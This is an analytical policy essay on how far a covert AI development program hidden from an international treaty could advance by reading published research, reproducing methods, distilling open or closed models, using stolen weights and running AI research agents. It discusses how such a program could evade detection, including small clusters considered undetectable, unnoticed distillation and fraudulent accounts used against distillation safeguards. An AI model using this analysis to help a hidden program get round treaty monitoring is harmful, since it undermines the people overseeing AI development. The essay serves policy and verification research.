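*Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis's article in the CIA's journal, concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge slows a weapons program without stopping it. One of his examples is Livermore. When the laboratory was new, its designers had all the written knowledge of Los Alamos, but their first two test bombs failed, partly because they were trying unfamiliar designs and materials. *Learning to build the bomb*, in Physics Today, describes a smaller delay, in which a nuclear program lost a number of machines and probably some weeks while learning a simple workshop habit by trial and error.

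Tacit knowledge can also become part of a product. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a technique for copying DNA. At first each laboratory depended on one technician who could make it work, but later any laboratory could buy a machine. Similarly, public AI libraries now handle much of the work of splitting a model across many chips. Software can also be copied more exactly than a laser. A program can run the same code and get nearly the same behaviour, provided that its chips and settings match. It still needs tacit knowledge to decide what to change when they don't match, or when the run is much larger than any the code's developers have tried.

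### Why reading requires research

In 1990, Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal used the term *absorptive capacity* for a company's ability to recognise useful outside knowledge, take it in and apply it. They used it to explain why some companies learn much more than others from the same public knowledge. Companies gain this ability largely by doing related research. For example, a chemist who has spent years on batteries is better at spotting the important new battery papers than an equally clever newcomer.

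Their model, slightly simplified, is:

usable knowledge = own research + absorptive capacity × share made public × others' research

Absorptive capacity is the share of what a group reads that it can use, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). It rises with the group's own research, so that research adds to the group's knowledge both directly and by helping it use more of what it reads.

Suppose that outsiders produce 100 units of research a year and publish 60 per cent of it. A weak hidden program does 5 units of its own and can absorb a fifth of what it reads. A stronger one does 10 units and can absorb half:

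| Hidden program | Own research | Gained by reading | Total | Total if outsiders publish half as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 5 | 12 | 17 | 11 |
| Strong | 10 | 30 | 40 | 25 |

These figures are invented. The strong program does 5 more units of research than the weak one and gets 18 more units from reading as a result, so a program that only read, to save chips and staff, would get less from its reading. The strong program also loses more from publication restraint (15 units) than the weak one does (6), and strong programs are the ones a treaty most needs to slow.

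Cohen and Levinthal studied American manufacturers, which were free to hire and to talk to suppliers, but Hamza's account fits their idea. According to Albright and O'Neill, the Iraqis became better at judging which information was useful as their own work advanced. An AI program would start from a stronger position than the Iraqis if its government could recruit researchers from a leading developer, because they would already know how to read the literature.

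### Reproducing DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1 with a paper on its reinforcement learning but without the training data or code, which gave outsiders a chance to run a similar test.

In the published method, the training software compares the mark for each attempt with the marks for the model's other attempts at the same question:

advantage = (mark − average mark) / standard deviation of the marks

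Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely. If a model gets a question right in two of eight attempts, each right answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

The formula fits on one line, and a competent programmer could turn it into code in a day. In *DAPO* (2025), a team led by ByteDance and Tsinghua University described what happened when it tried. The team applied a plain version of the method to Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-32B and tested the result on the 2024 papers of AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. DeepSeek had reported 47 per cent for a Qwen model of the same size. The team got 30, which is about five fewer problems out of thirty. It then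 added its own changes one at a time:

| Change to the training | AIME score (%) |
|---|---|
| Plain version of the published method | 30 |
| Ignore attempts cut off for being too long | 36 |
| Let unlikely words become more likely faster | 38 |
| Penalise overlong answers gradually | 41 |
| Give every token equal weight | 42 |
| Replace questions whose attempts are all right or all wrong | 50 |

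The last change deals with the zeros in the formula. As a model improves, there are more questions that it gets right on every attempt, so more of each batch is wasted unless the software finds harder questions. A reader could work this out from the equation, but would be much more likely to notice it after watching a real training run stall.

Following the paper alone therefore gave a much worse result than DeepSeek's, but a capable team made up the difference in about two months. The team also used different training questions, so missing instructions may not explain the whole 17-point gap. Once it was known that the approach worked, another Chinese project, Open-Reasoner-Zero, found a different way to do it, using an older training algorithm. It slightly beat DeepSeek's score at around the same time and reported needing only a tenth as many training steps.

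ByteDance is one of China's largest AI developers, so its experience is little guide to what a group of beginners could do. A hidden program staffed by former employees of such a company might do as well. It might not have to, because the DAPO team published its code, data and changes, so anyone could then download a working recipe. When outsiders are free to work on a published method and publish what they find, they can quickly fill its gaps, and the program gains from their work as well as from the original paper. If a treaty stopped the follow-up papers, the program's staff would have to find each missing detail themselves.

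### AI agents in place of experienced staff

A hidden program could also have AI agents do some of this work. In tests, agents' success at reproducing research varies widely depending on what they receive.

CORE-Bench, a test from researchers at Princeton University, gives an agent the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to run the code and report the results. When the test appeared in 2024, the best agent succeeded on about a fifth of the hardest tasks. In December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 95 per cent after the researchers corrected marking errors, and they declared the test solved.

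PaperBench, which OpenAI published in April 2025, is much harder. An agent gets one of twenty machine-learning papers and has to write all its code without seeing the original. The best agent then available scored 21 per cent. On three of the papers, machine-learning PhD holders and students scored 41 per cent after 48 hours, while OpenAI's o1 model scored 27 per cent. Models have improved a lot since then, so these scores are a poor guide to what agents can do in late 2026.

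Agents were thus already good at getting other people's software to run by the end of 2025. This work takes up a lot of engineers' time, so a small hidden staff would benefit greatly from handing it to agents. Agents' skill at it also makes published code more useful to such a program than a paper without code. An agent may supply some tacit knowledge too, because it has trained on many public discussions of what goes wrong and how to fix it. It is less likely to know about faults that only appear on tens of thousands of chips.

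Both tests also start from a paper that someone has already judged worth reproducing. A hidden program has to choose for itself from thousands of new papers, many of which report improvements that others fail to replicate. AI agents could test large numbers of them, but each trial uses chip time.

### What a silent reader misses

A group that publishes its methods gets free criticism from outsiders. In March 2025, *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, by Liu and colleagues, showed that DeepSeek's training formula penalised long wrong answers too lightly, which encouraged models to write longer answers when they were wrong. A hidden program's staff could also read the correction, but if they had invented a formula with a similar fault, no outsider would have examined it.

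They would also lack independent tests of their results. Dobson and Selden did not know whether their bomb design would work until an experienced designer told them. An AI team can measure its model on public tests, but it can easily fool itself by choosing methods that happen to suit those tests. Outside users find such mistakes because they try things the team did not think of.

News would reach the program late. The first TEA laser worked early in 1968, but the Canadians kept it classified for two years. Most British scientists learned of it from a short magazine item in January 1970, and the first formal journal article came out that June. Collins found that scientists usually learned who had done what from talk at conferences before they read about it. AI researchers post papers online much faster than this, but they still discuss unfinished work and failed ideas with colleagues, which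 can save them from spending months on a method that other laboratories have given up on.

People share such things more readily with those who can offer something in return. The laser builders told Collins that anyone was welcome to look around, but some answered only the questions visitors thought to ask. One admitted that he had "always told the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". Researchers in a hidden program could not even ask questions about their real work.

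The British laser laboratories suffered from a milder form of this isolation, because they saw each other as competitors. One believed that it had to shape its laser's electrodes very precisely to a set of equations, which it found impossible. Another British laboratory had filed the electrodes roughly into shape by hand, and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked well. Collins estimated that talking to each other would have saved about six months and £2,000.

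## Whether published methods work on a small number of chips

In warning that dangerous clusters will keep shrinking, MIRI assumes that a better method saves everyone the same share of computation. But large laboratories develop many of these methods for very large training runs, and some may be of little use with fewer chips. If so, a hidden program might get only part of the benefit of published research, even if it read every paper.

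### The chips needed to develop a method

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) looked at how much computation researchers needed to develop the methods. Barnett, who works at MIRI, listed 36 innovations that Meta and DeepSeek used in the base training of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He went back to the paper that introduced each one, added up the operations for every model its researchers trained, and recorded their hardware.

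About half of the innovations needed no more computation than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, and about half could have been developed on eight H100s. Google's researchers developed the transformer on one machine with eight older chips, which together were less than a tenth as fast as a single H100. Scher considers a cluster of eight H100s effectively undetectable.

The hardware figure is the weaker of the two because Barnett could not find the hardware for 13 of the 36 methods, including six of the seven that used the most computation. His count of operations covers all 36, but it leaves out failed experiments and later tests on larger models. He also had to leave out anything closed companies have not published, and he did not study post-training.

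The amount of computation needed is also rising. It grew about 2.5-fold a year among innovations that needed more than a negligible amount. If the trends continue, a typical innovation in 2028 will take about 1,000 H100s. But researchers with few chips would probably use them more carefully than the people Barnett studied.

A hidden site with 75,000 H100e would have plenty of hardware for this kind of work. The project on the list that used the most compute, a way of training models to predict several tokens at once, took 3.85 × 10^23 operations. At the efficiency of DeepSeek's cluster, the site could repeat it in about five hours. Barnett's result matters more for limits on small clusters. He thinks such limits would not dramatically slow the invention of new methods unless governments combined them with other measures, such as laws. He also doubts that American export controls on chips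 do much to slow such research in rival states.

### What a method saves at different scales

A method that researchers can invent on eight chips may save much more on 8,000. To compare two methods, researchers use the *compute-equivalent gain*:

gain = computation needed with the old method / computation needed with the new method

The gain from a new method is the computation the old method needs to reach a given performance, divided by the computation the new one needs to reach the same performance. If the old method needs 600 units and the new one needs 200, the gain is 3. Most earlier work treated this gain as a fixed number for each method. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested whether it changes with the size of the run.

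The researchers began with a tiny transformer of 3.6 million parameters and changed one component at a time, such as how it represented word order, how it kept the numbers inside the network in a stable range, or how its parameters were adjusted during training. Each improvement gave less than a twofold gain, and the gains overlapped. Multiplying them together, along with the gain from the transformer itself, would give a 21.7-fold gain over an older design, but the measured total was 7.9-fold.

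When the team trained larger models with and without most of the newer components, the gain from them hardly changed. The older design, the LSTM (long short-term memory network), was common in language models before the transformer, and here the result was different. The transformer's advantage over it grew with the size of the run:

| Size of training run | Transformer's gain over the LSTM |
|---|---|
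| Very small experiment | 7.9 |
| Larger experiment | 29 |
| Typical notable model of 2017 | 77 |
| Typical notable model of 2023 (1.3 × 10^22 operations) | 352 |

The last two figures are extrapolated well beyond the experiments, and the last one is also based on an early rule for dividing computation between a larger model and more training text. In 2020, OpenAI researchers recommended spending most additional computation on larger models. In 2022, DeepMind researchers found that the amount of training text should grow as fast as the model. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that this correction saved little computation in the range the OpenAI team had tested, but gave a 3.7-fold gain for a typical notable model of 2023.

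All the other changes they counted contributed a combined 2.6-fold gain. Multiplying the three gains gives a total of roughly 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88 per cent of this on a logarithmic scale, which counts every doubling equally. In runs of 10^16 operations, progress over the same period might have been only twentyfold, less than the 32-fold improvement they expect from chips in ten years.

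The total is very uncertain. It could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860 if the difference between the two designs' trends were a quarter smaller or larger, even with the small experiments' results held fixed. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* objects that the team used LSTM runs of under 10^17 operations to estimate gains in runs many thousands of times larger. The objection was to an earlier version of the paper, which extrapolated further and reported a total above 20,000, but it applies to the revised version too. The evidence that the transformer's advantage grows with scale is much better than the evidence for how large it becomes.

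Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from August 2026, argues that Gundlach and colleagues may have underestimated scale dependence. They gave mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token, a fixed gain of 2. Forethought cites one study that found a gain of 7 at 10^22 operations and another that found a gain of 20 at 10^20. The gain increased with scale in both studies, though they disagree about its size.

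Forethought also thinks reinforcement learning probably works better at larger scales, because a model has to succeed at a task sometimes before training can reward it. It admits the evidence is inconclusive. Some methods may even work better in small runs. Forethought cites a study in which removing poor text from the training data helped when computation was scarce but did harm when it was abundant.

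### A worked example

Suppose researchers publish a method with a gain of 2 in a run of 10^22 operations, and the gain doubles each time the run becomes ten times larger. This is close to the rate that Gundlach and colleagues' curves imply for the transformer. Here the gain shows how many times more computation the old method would need to match the run:

| User | Run with the new method | Gain | Equivalent run with the old method |
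|---|---|---|---|
| Small legal cluster (16 H100e) | 10^22 | 2 | 2 × 10^22 |
| Hidden site (75,000 H100e) | 10^26 | 32 | 3.2 × 10^27 |
| Declared developer (7.5 million H100e) | 10^28 | 128 | 1.3 × 10^30 |

The hidden site could finish its run in about 52 days at the efficiency of DeepSeek's cluster. The old method would have taken about four and a half years to get the same result. The declared developer benefits even more. It has 100 times as many chips, but its run is worth 400 times as much as the site's once both adopt the method. The method therefore leaves the hidden program further behind the frontier, even though it brings any fixed dangerous capability much closer.

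A 52-day run on 75,000 H100e would use thousands of times as much compute as the typical notable model of 2023 in Gundlach and colleagues' calculation, so it should get nearly the full benefit of the transformer and other established methods. It would mainly miss out on methods that help only in runs above about 10^26 operations. Scale dependence is a much greater handicap for a group hiding a few dozen chips.

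Forethought thinks the cap on training runs in MIRI's proposed treaty would work better than MIRI expects, because methods would improve more slowly if nobody could do larger runs. That would weaken the case for also restricting research. Forethought also thinks it would be hard to slow the discovery of new methods under the AI Futures Project's proposed treaty, which would let declared runs grow from 10^26 operations to 10^32 by 2035, since larger runs make good methods easier to notice.

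A hidden site would ignore MIRI's cap. Methods that researchers at declared sites had tested under the cap would probably work at the hidden site, and those that depend on scale would work better than in any legal run. Under the AI Futures Project's plan, researchers might discover more methods, but many could require runs too large for the hidden site.

### Estimates of the yearly rate

MIRI's figure of a threefold yearly gain comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which analysed hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. The paper treats better methods as if they made the network and its training text larger each year. It estimates that the computation base training needs to reach a given performance halved about every eight months.

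This assumes that every laboratory had equally good methods in a given year. The laboratories with the most chips may also have had the best methods, which makes it hard to separate the effect of chips from the effect of methods. Epoch AI's newsletter, whose author worked on the 2024 paper, calls this a potentially devastating criticism, because correcting for it could make the growth rate up to nine times slower.

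In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026), Patel and Han trained small models on combinations of public training recipes and public text collections, using one of each from several years between 2019 and 2025. In their largest runs, the best text gave a 12-fold gain over the 2019 collection, while the newest recipe gave a 3.7-fold gain. Together, recipes and text improved by only 1.57-fold a year.

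Their largest runs used 10^19 operations, which sixteen H100s could do in about ten minutes. They warn that large models may benefit less from carefully chosen text, because such models have the capacity to learn from worse text too. They also think newer recipes mainly helped by making large runs possible, since they kept training from becoming unstable or running out of memory, a benefit that a test on small models hardly measures.

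Ho, Denain and colleagues combined results from 38 tests into one scale of general capability in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Their estimate was higher than the 2024 paper's. They estimated how much capability rose with computation within families of similar models, then attributed the remaining improvement to better methods and data. They had only 12 models for the first step, all from Meta's Llama series, which helps to explain their very wide range.

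| Source | What it estimates | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Public recipes and text in small runs | 1.57 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Selected innovations, extrapolated to 2023 | 2.1 |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Base training, 2012–2023 | about 3 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | General capability | about 6 (1–50) |
| Epoch AI's newsletter | All training, including post-training (best guess) | about 10 (2–50) |

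Other estimates fall near the low end. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) cites a guess of about fourfold by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and an estimate of about threefold based on the falling price of using open models. These estimates measure different things, so their agreement with the 2024 paper does not strongly confirm it.

### Why followers improve faster

These estimates mostly concern progress in general. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how quickly the training computation needed to match an existing model falls. For each of several capability levels, its author found the first model to reach that level and the later models that did so with record low amounts of computation. The computation needed for the typical level fell 16-fold each year, and a weighted average gave about 60-fold. After considering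 other research, the author's best guess was 20-fold, with an 80 per cent range from 2 to 200.

This catch-up rate applies to a hidden program trying to match a published model, because the program knows that the goal is possible, may have a description of the method, and can use the published model to produce training examples. Epoch AI cites an early example of distillation in which a smaller model, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of the original model's abilities with 3 per cent of the original's training computation.

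Ho, Denain and colleagues tried to exclude distilled models from their main estimate to isolate the effect of training computation. MIRI's author objects that followers will normally use whatever models already exist. This objection seems right for a hidden program, because it can distil a downloaded model at its own site without anyone noticing. If the best models are closed, the program has to use a weaker teacher or risk attracting attention.

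Better data may explain much of the speed as well. Epoch AI notes that if efficiency rose tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, although their designs are not very different. It says Beren Millidge makes the best case that most of the improvement came from data. Developers used to train on messy web pages but now use heavily processed text, much of it generated by other models for particular tasks. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Millidge adds that new designs and training algorithms had recently begun to contribute more.

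A program that downloads improved text or uses an open model to write its own can therefore gain a lot without a new training algorithm. But the most valuable data is often private, and producing synthetic text takes chip time. MIRI's calculation counts only the base training of the final model, not the computation used to train the teacher model or the extra computation that reasoning models use to answer questions.

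In the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*, a critic argued that the estimate was too high, since newer models may do well partly because their developers trained them for the tests. The critic also suspected that two models, Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, had used far more computation than they needed, which distorted the result. When the author removed both, the typical rate stayed at 16-fold a year and the average fell to 44-fold. The average deserves little trust, because even without Grok 3, one capability level implied an absurd gain of more than 3,000-fold a year.

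The critic nevertheless agreed that threefold a year was too low an estimate for catching up with existing models, and forecast that the cost of matching one DeepSeek model would fall about 13-fold in the following year. The hidden site would need about eight and a half months to repeat the estimated computation behind Grok 4. A year later, matching Grok 4 would take nearly three months at the threefold rate, but only about two weeks at twentyfold.

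A hidden program can catch up only to the best model that others have built. If a treaty halts declared development, the program can keep reducing the compute needed to reach that level, but it has no stronger model to learn from and no outside evidence that the next step works. The slower rates for progress in general are then a better guide to what it can do beyond that level.

### Choosing what to try

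A program with few chips might also choose the wrong methods. Scher reports that, according to people in the industry, many ideas that work well in small experiments disappoint in large ones. For example, later researchers traced a mistake in OpenAI's 2020 advice on model size partly to the small models in the company's experiments. Developers who followed that advice would have wasted computation in much larger runs.

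Small tests can also lead a team to reject a method that would work better at a larger scale. In the worked example, the new method overtakes the old one at 10^21 operations but is only half as efficient at 10^20, so a team that tested it at 10^20 would probably reject it. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that such methods may exist. If they do, laboratories with few chips may have missed some.

A follower can avoid many of these mistakes because others publish the results of their large runs. Barnett lists 36 innovations that worked in the final training of large models. The DeepMind study that corrected OpenAI's advice used about 10^23 operations, which would take eight H100s about five months at full speed. Its main recommendation is to increase text and model size together, which a follower can do without repeating the study.

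But developers don't always trust published results enough to skip their own tests. Barnett's list includes a method that teaches models to fill in text missing from the middle of a passage. American researchers used 6.6 × 10^22 operations to develop it. DeepSeek later used more, 8.6 × 10^22, to check it before adopting it.

Closed companies usually don't publish the results of such tests, and under MIRI's cap nobody could legally run new ones above 10^24 operations. A hidden program would have to find out for itself which new ideas still work in larger runs. With 75,000 H100e, it could do about 700 test runs of 10^24 operations a year if it did nothing else. With 1,000, it could do only nine, so it would depend much more on other people's results.

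## Whether a program that only absorbs can pass the best open models

A hidden program can reach the open frontier on its first day by downloading the best open-weight model. It *passes* the open frontier when it has a private model more capable than any the public can download. That model may still be below the closed frontier. For example, if the best open model completes 50% of a set of programming tasks and the best closed model completes 80%, a hidden model that completes 60% has passed the open frontier but not the closed one.

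A program can pass the best open models much more easily if open developers stop releasing better ones. While releases continue, a program that spends two months improving a downloaded model may find that the next free one is just as good. If a treaty stopped those releases, the same improvement could keep the program ahead of the public for years.

A hidden program could also pass the best open models more easily in one skill than in general. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that Moonshot weakened Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking abilities by removing hacking-related material from its training, but kept the model's general coding skills. If other open developers did the same, a hidden program that taught a downloaded model to hack could pass the best open models at hacking, even if it only matched them at everything else.

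A program with many chips can also get better results from a downloaded model without training it, by having the model attempt a task hundreds of times and keeping an attempt that works. This helps when a computer can check the answer, for example by running tests on code, but much less when a person has to judge whether a research idea is good.

### Whether further training adds new abilities

A hidden program could give an open model more reinforcement learning. Researchers disagree about whether this teaches a model anything new or only makes it do reliably what it could already do occasionally.

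Yue, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) took the second view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They gave models many attempts at each question and counted the question as solved if any attempt was right. This measure is called pass@k, where k is the number of attempts. If a model has a chance p of answering correctly each time, then:

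pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models when given one attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models caught up and often overtook them. On one set of science and maths questions, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more than its reinforcement-learning version when both had 128 attempts.

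An invented example with two questions shows how this can happen:

| Model | Chance on question A | Chance on question B | Average score, 1 attempt | Average score, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5% | 2% | 3.5% | 99.7% |
| After training | 80% | 0% | 40% | 50% |

Training made the model more than ten times as good on a single attempt. But it also made the model favour the approach that works on question A, so it never solves question B. A program that trained a downloaded model this way would have a more useful tool, but the model would not solve a wider range of problems.

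Researchers at Nvidia replied that earlier experiments had stopped too soon. In *ProRL* (2025), they trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems, including maths, programming and logic puzzles. The trained model could solve some kinds of puzzle that the original failed no matter how many attempts it had. It improved most on tasks where the original was weakest. But on some maths tests, the team saw the same narrowing that Yue and colleagues had found.

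The Nvidia run took about 16,000 H100-hours, which the hidden site with 75,000 H100e could supply in 13 minutes. But the model had only 1.5 billion parameters, and DeepSeek had already trained it on R1's outputs. The result is weak evidence about what long training would do for a model that is hundreds of times larger and that its developer has already trained heavily.

Part of the disagreement is about measurement. A model that makes hundreds of attempts at a maths question may get the right answer by luck. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted an answer only if the reasoning was also correct. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model at every number of attempts on some tests.

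In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025; a different Yue) tried to settle the matter by training small models from scratch on artificial problems, so that they knew exactly what each model had seen. They found that reinforcement learning added real ability when the practice problems were slightly too hard for the model, but not when the model had already mastered them. They also found that a model could apply a skill in an unfamiliar setting only if its base training had included at least a little material from that setting.

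This makes sense of both results. A hidden program could probably train an open model somewhat beyond its original abilities, but only in areas that the base training had prepared it for. It would also need problems of the right difficulty, which companies mostly keep private. Gains from any one method eventually run out too. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, found that performance levels off as developers use more chip time, and that the level it reaches depends on the method.

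A skilled team can still improve its models considerably without a new base model, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report, Z.ai then released GLM-5.4 in November, building on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company claims that a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times as large. A hidden program would need similarly skilled engineers and similar practice tasks to do the same.

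### Copying closed models

Distillation from a closed model can take a program past the best open models because the closed model is already better than they are. Early attempts gave poor results. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace, Snell and colleagues (2023) trained open models on answers from ChatGPT. Human judges rated about 70 per cent of the trained models' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But the models had mostly picked up ChatGPT's style. On tests of factual knowledge and programming they had hardly improved, except on tasks that the training answers covered heavily.

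Distillation works better now, partly because base models already contain much more knowledge. Newer teachers also include reasoning models, which write out their steps, so the student can learn from the working as well as the answer. DeepSeek trained Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1, and the resulting model scored 72.6 per cent on the 2024 AIME papers. A model of the same size that DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning instead scored 47 per cent. Yue and colleagues also found that distillation, unlike reinforcement learning, could widen the range of problems a model solved.

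DeepSeek thought that going beyond existing limits might still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. The White House has said that copies lack the full capabilities of the originals, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). A hidden program that relied on distillation might therefore end up ahead of the best open models but behind the best closed ones.

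In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling its Claude models on a large scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives these figures:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Skills it sought, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, marking other answers, avoiding censored topics |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, using software tools, analysing data and images |
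| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, using software tools |

Anthropic counted about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in total. It caught MiniMax while the company was still training its model. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to the new model within a day. Anthropic said it was highly confident that it had identified the right companies, but outsiders cannot check most of its evidence. Anthropic also competes with these companies and campaigns for tighter limits on their access to chips.

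These exchanges could not have replaced base training. Even at 5,000 tokens each, a generous guess, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would total 65 billion tokens, about 0.4 per cent of the text DeepSeek used for V3. The exchanges could have mattered much more in post-training, where hundreds of thousands of good examples can make a large difference. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were less than a fifth of the number of examples it used for its Qwen model.

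Moonshot denies that distillation produced the gains in its later Kimi K3 and credits changes to the model's architecture. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that outside researchers also saw a lack of evidence. Chinese officials told their American counterparts in July that distillation was a standard technique. They were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but promised nothing specific, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai presents the accusations as a pretext for new controls on technology.

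Anthropic has since made larger accusations. It told two senators that Alibaba had made 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between April and June, according to Tom's Hardware (*Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba illicitly distilled its models*). In September, it said it suspected several Chinese developers of distilling its models through nearly 200 million exchanges.

Until November, the American government responded mostly with warnings. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* describes an April White House memorandum that promised to share information with AI companies. It also describes a bill that would publicly list offenders and let the president impose sanctions, which a House committee approved that month. According to Benedict Collins (2026), in *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China’s military and intelligence*, the administration held off on putting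 DeepSeek on a trade blacklist for its alleged help to China's military, to avoid raising tensions with Beijing before a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions for covert distillation that amounted to theft.

In September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency jointly accused six Chinese companies of making distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how they build models, as quoted in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026). The agencies also said that DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost left out what it spent on getting data through distillation.

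Sources still disagree about whether distillation is central to Chinese developers' progress. Just Security, which favours sanctions, said in the spring that the public record did not show how central it was to any particular laboratory. An American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people who know the Chinese developers' operations said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and design.

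Recent delays suggest that distillation matters a good deal. Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters. One of Reuters' unnamed sources said that better safeguards against distillation partly caused the delay. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said that such safeguards would slow intermediate releases first, because those depend on post-training. He thought limits on computing power would have a major effect on the large base-training runs that flagship models need.

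Developers blocked from using one teacher model also turn to others. GSMinfo's *Ограничения США и защита OpenAI и Anthropic затормозили разработку ИИ-моделей в Китае*, a Russian-language summary of the Reuters report, says that Moonshot turned to models from Google and Meta when OpenAI's and Anthropic's became harder to use.

A hidden program can benefit from a closed model's answers without querying the model itself. If Moonshot trains Kimi on Claude's answers and publishes the weights, anyone who downloads Kimi gets some of the capability it gained from them. But this cannot take the program past the best open models, because everyone else can download the same weights. To get ahead, the program would need answers that open developers have not used. It could query a closed model itself and risk discovery, or its government could take over answers that a domestic company collected before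 the treaty, which new safeguards would not affect.

### Stolen methods and weights

If a hidden program stole the weights of the best closed model, it would immediately pass the best open models. The best-documented theft, however, was of methods rather than weights. In January 2026, a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on 14 counts of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Ding took more than 1,000 files about Google's AI supercomputers while secretly serving as chief technology officer of a Chinese startup. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party calls it the first American conviction for AI-related economic espionage.

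The files described Google's chips and the systems that make thousands of chips work together. Published papers explain little about running such systems, so a hidden program would want this kind of knowledge, but some of it applied to hardware that only Google uses. Ding's conviction for taking the files does not show that anyone built a better model with them. He started copying them in 2022, and prosecutors did not charge him until March 2024, so stolen methods can be in use long before anyone discovers the theft.

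The House committee goes further and says that China could not have a competitive AI industry without foreign equipment and chips, and without capabilities stolen from American laboratories. It uses "steal" broadly, to include distillation, smuggling and some conduct that existing law does not clearly forbid. Its report describes no theft of a leading American model's weights.

That is limited reassurance, since successful spying leaves little evidence for a court. Scher thinks companies' security is unlikely to withstand a well-resourced state. But stolen weights would have the same limits as downloaded ones, and the program would still have to do original work to improve on them.

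### Open models in place of researchers

An open model could also help a program surpass the best open models by doing research. The program would then be developing new methods, not just absorbing published ones, even though it got the model for free. Scher thinks that automating forbidden research requires unmonitored chips and the weights of a capable enough AI. An open release of such an AI gives everyone the weights.

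Current AI systems are good research engineers but do not yet seem to be good independent researchers. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Anthropic's Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the outcome was similar. Two cases are too few to show how often agents would fail, but they are closer to the work a hidden program would need done than tests in which an agent reproduces a finished paper.

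AI companies have reported faster progress since then. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said its systems could do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people still set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that people had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. Anthropic said in the same month that Claude, under human supervision, had led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Both companies measured their own progress, and Anthropic used its own models as raters. Both also used closed models, and the best open models are several months behind those.

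Even with these limits, an open model could let a hidden program run with fewer people. Engineers who no longer write routine code can supervise more experiments, and a smaller staff has fewer potential whistleblowers. The program would still need a few people who can recognise a bad result, at least until models can do that too.

It would not need fewer chips. Suppose the hidden site uses half of its 75,000 H100e to run agents and the other half to test their ideas. If each copy of the model needs 64 chips and serves 30 agents at once (the 30 is a guess), the site could run about 17,500 agents. That is within Scher's estimate of the number of people worldwide who matter to frontier AI research. But each agent would have only about two chips for its experiments, and two H100s would take about eight weeks to do a run of 10^22 operations, so most of the agents would spend their time waiting.

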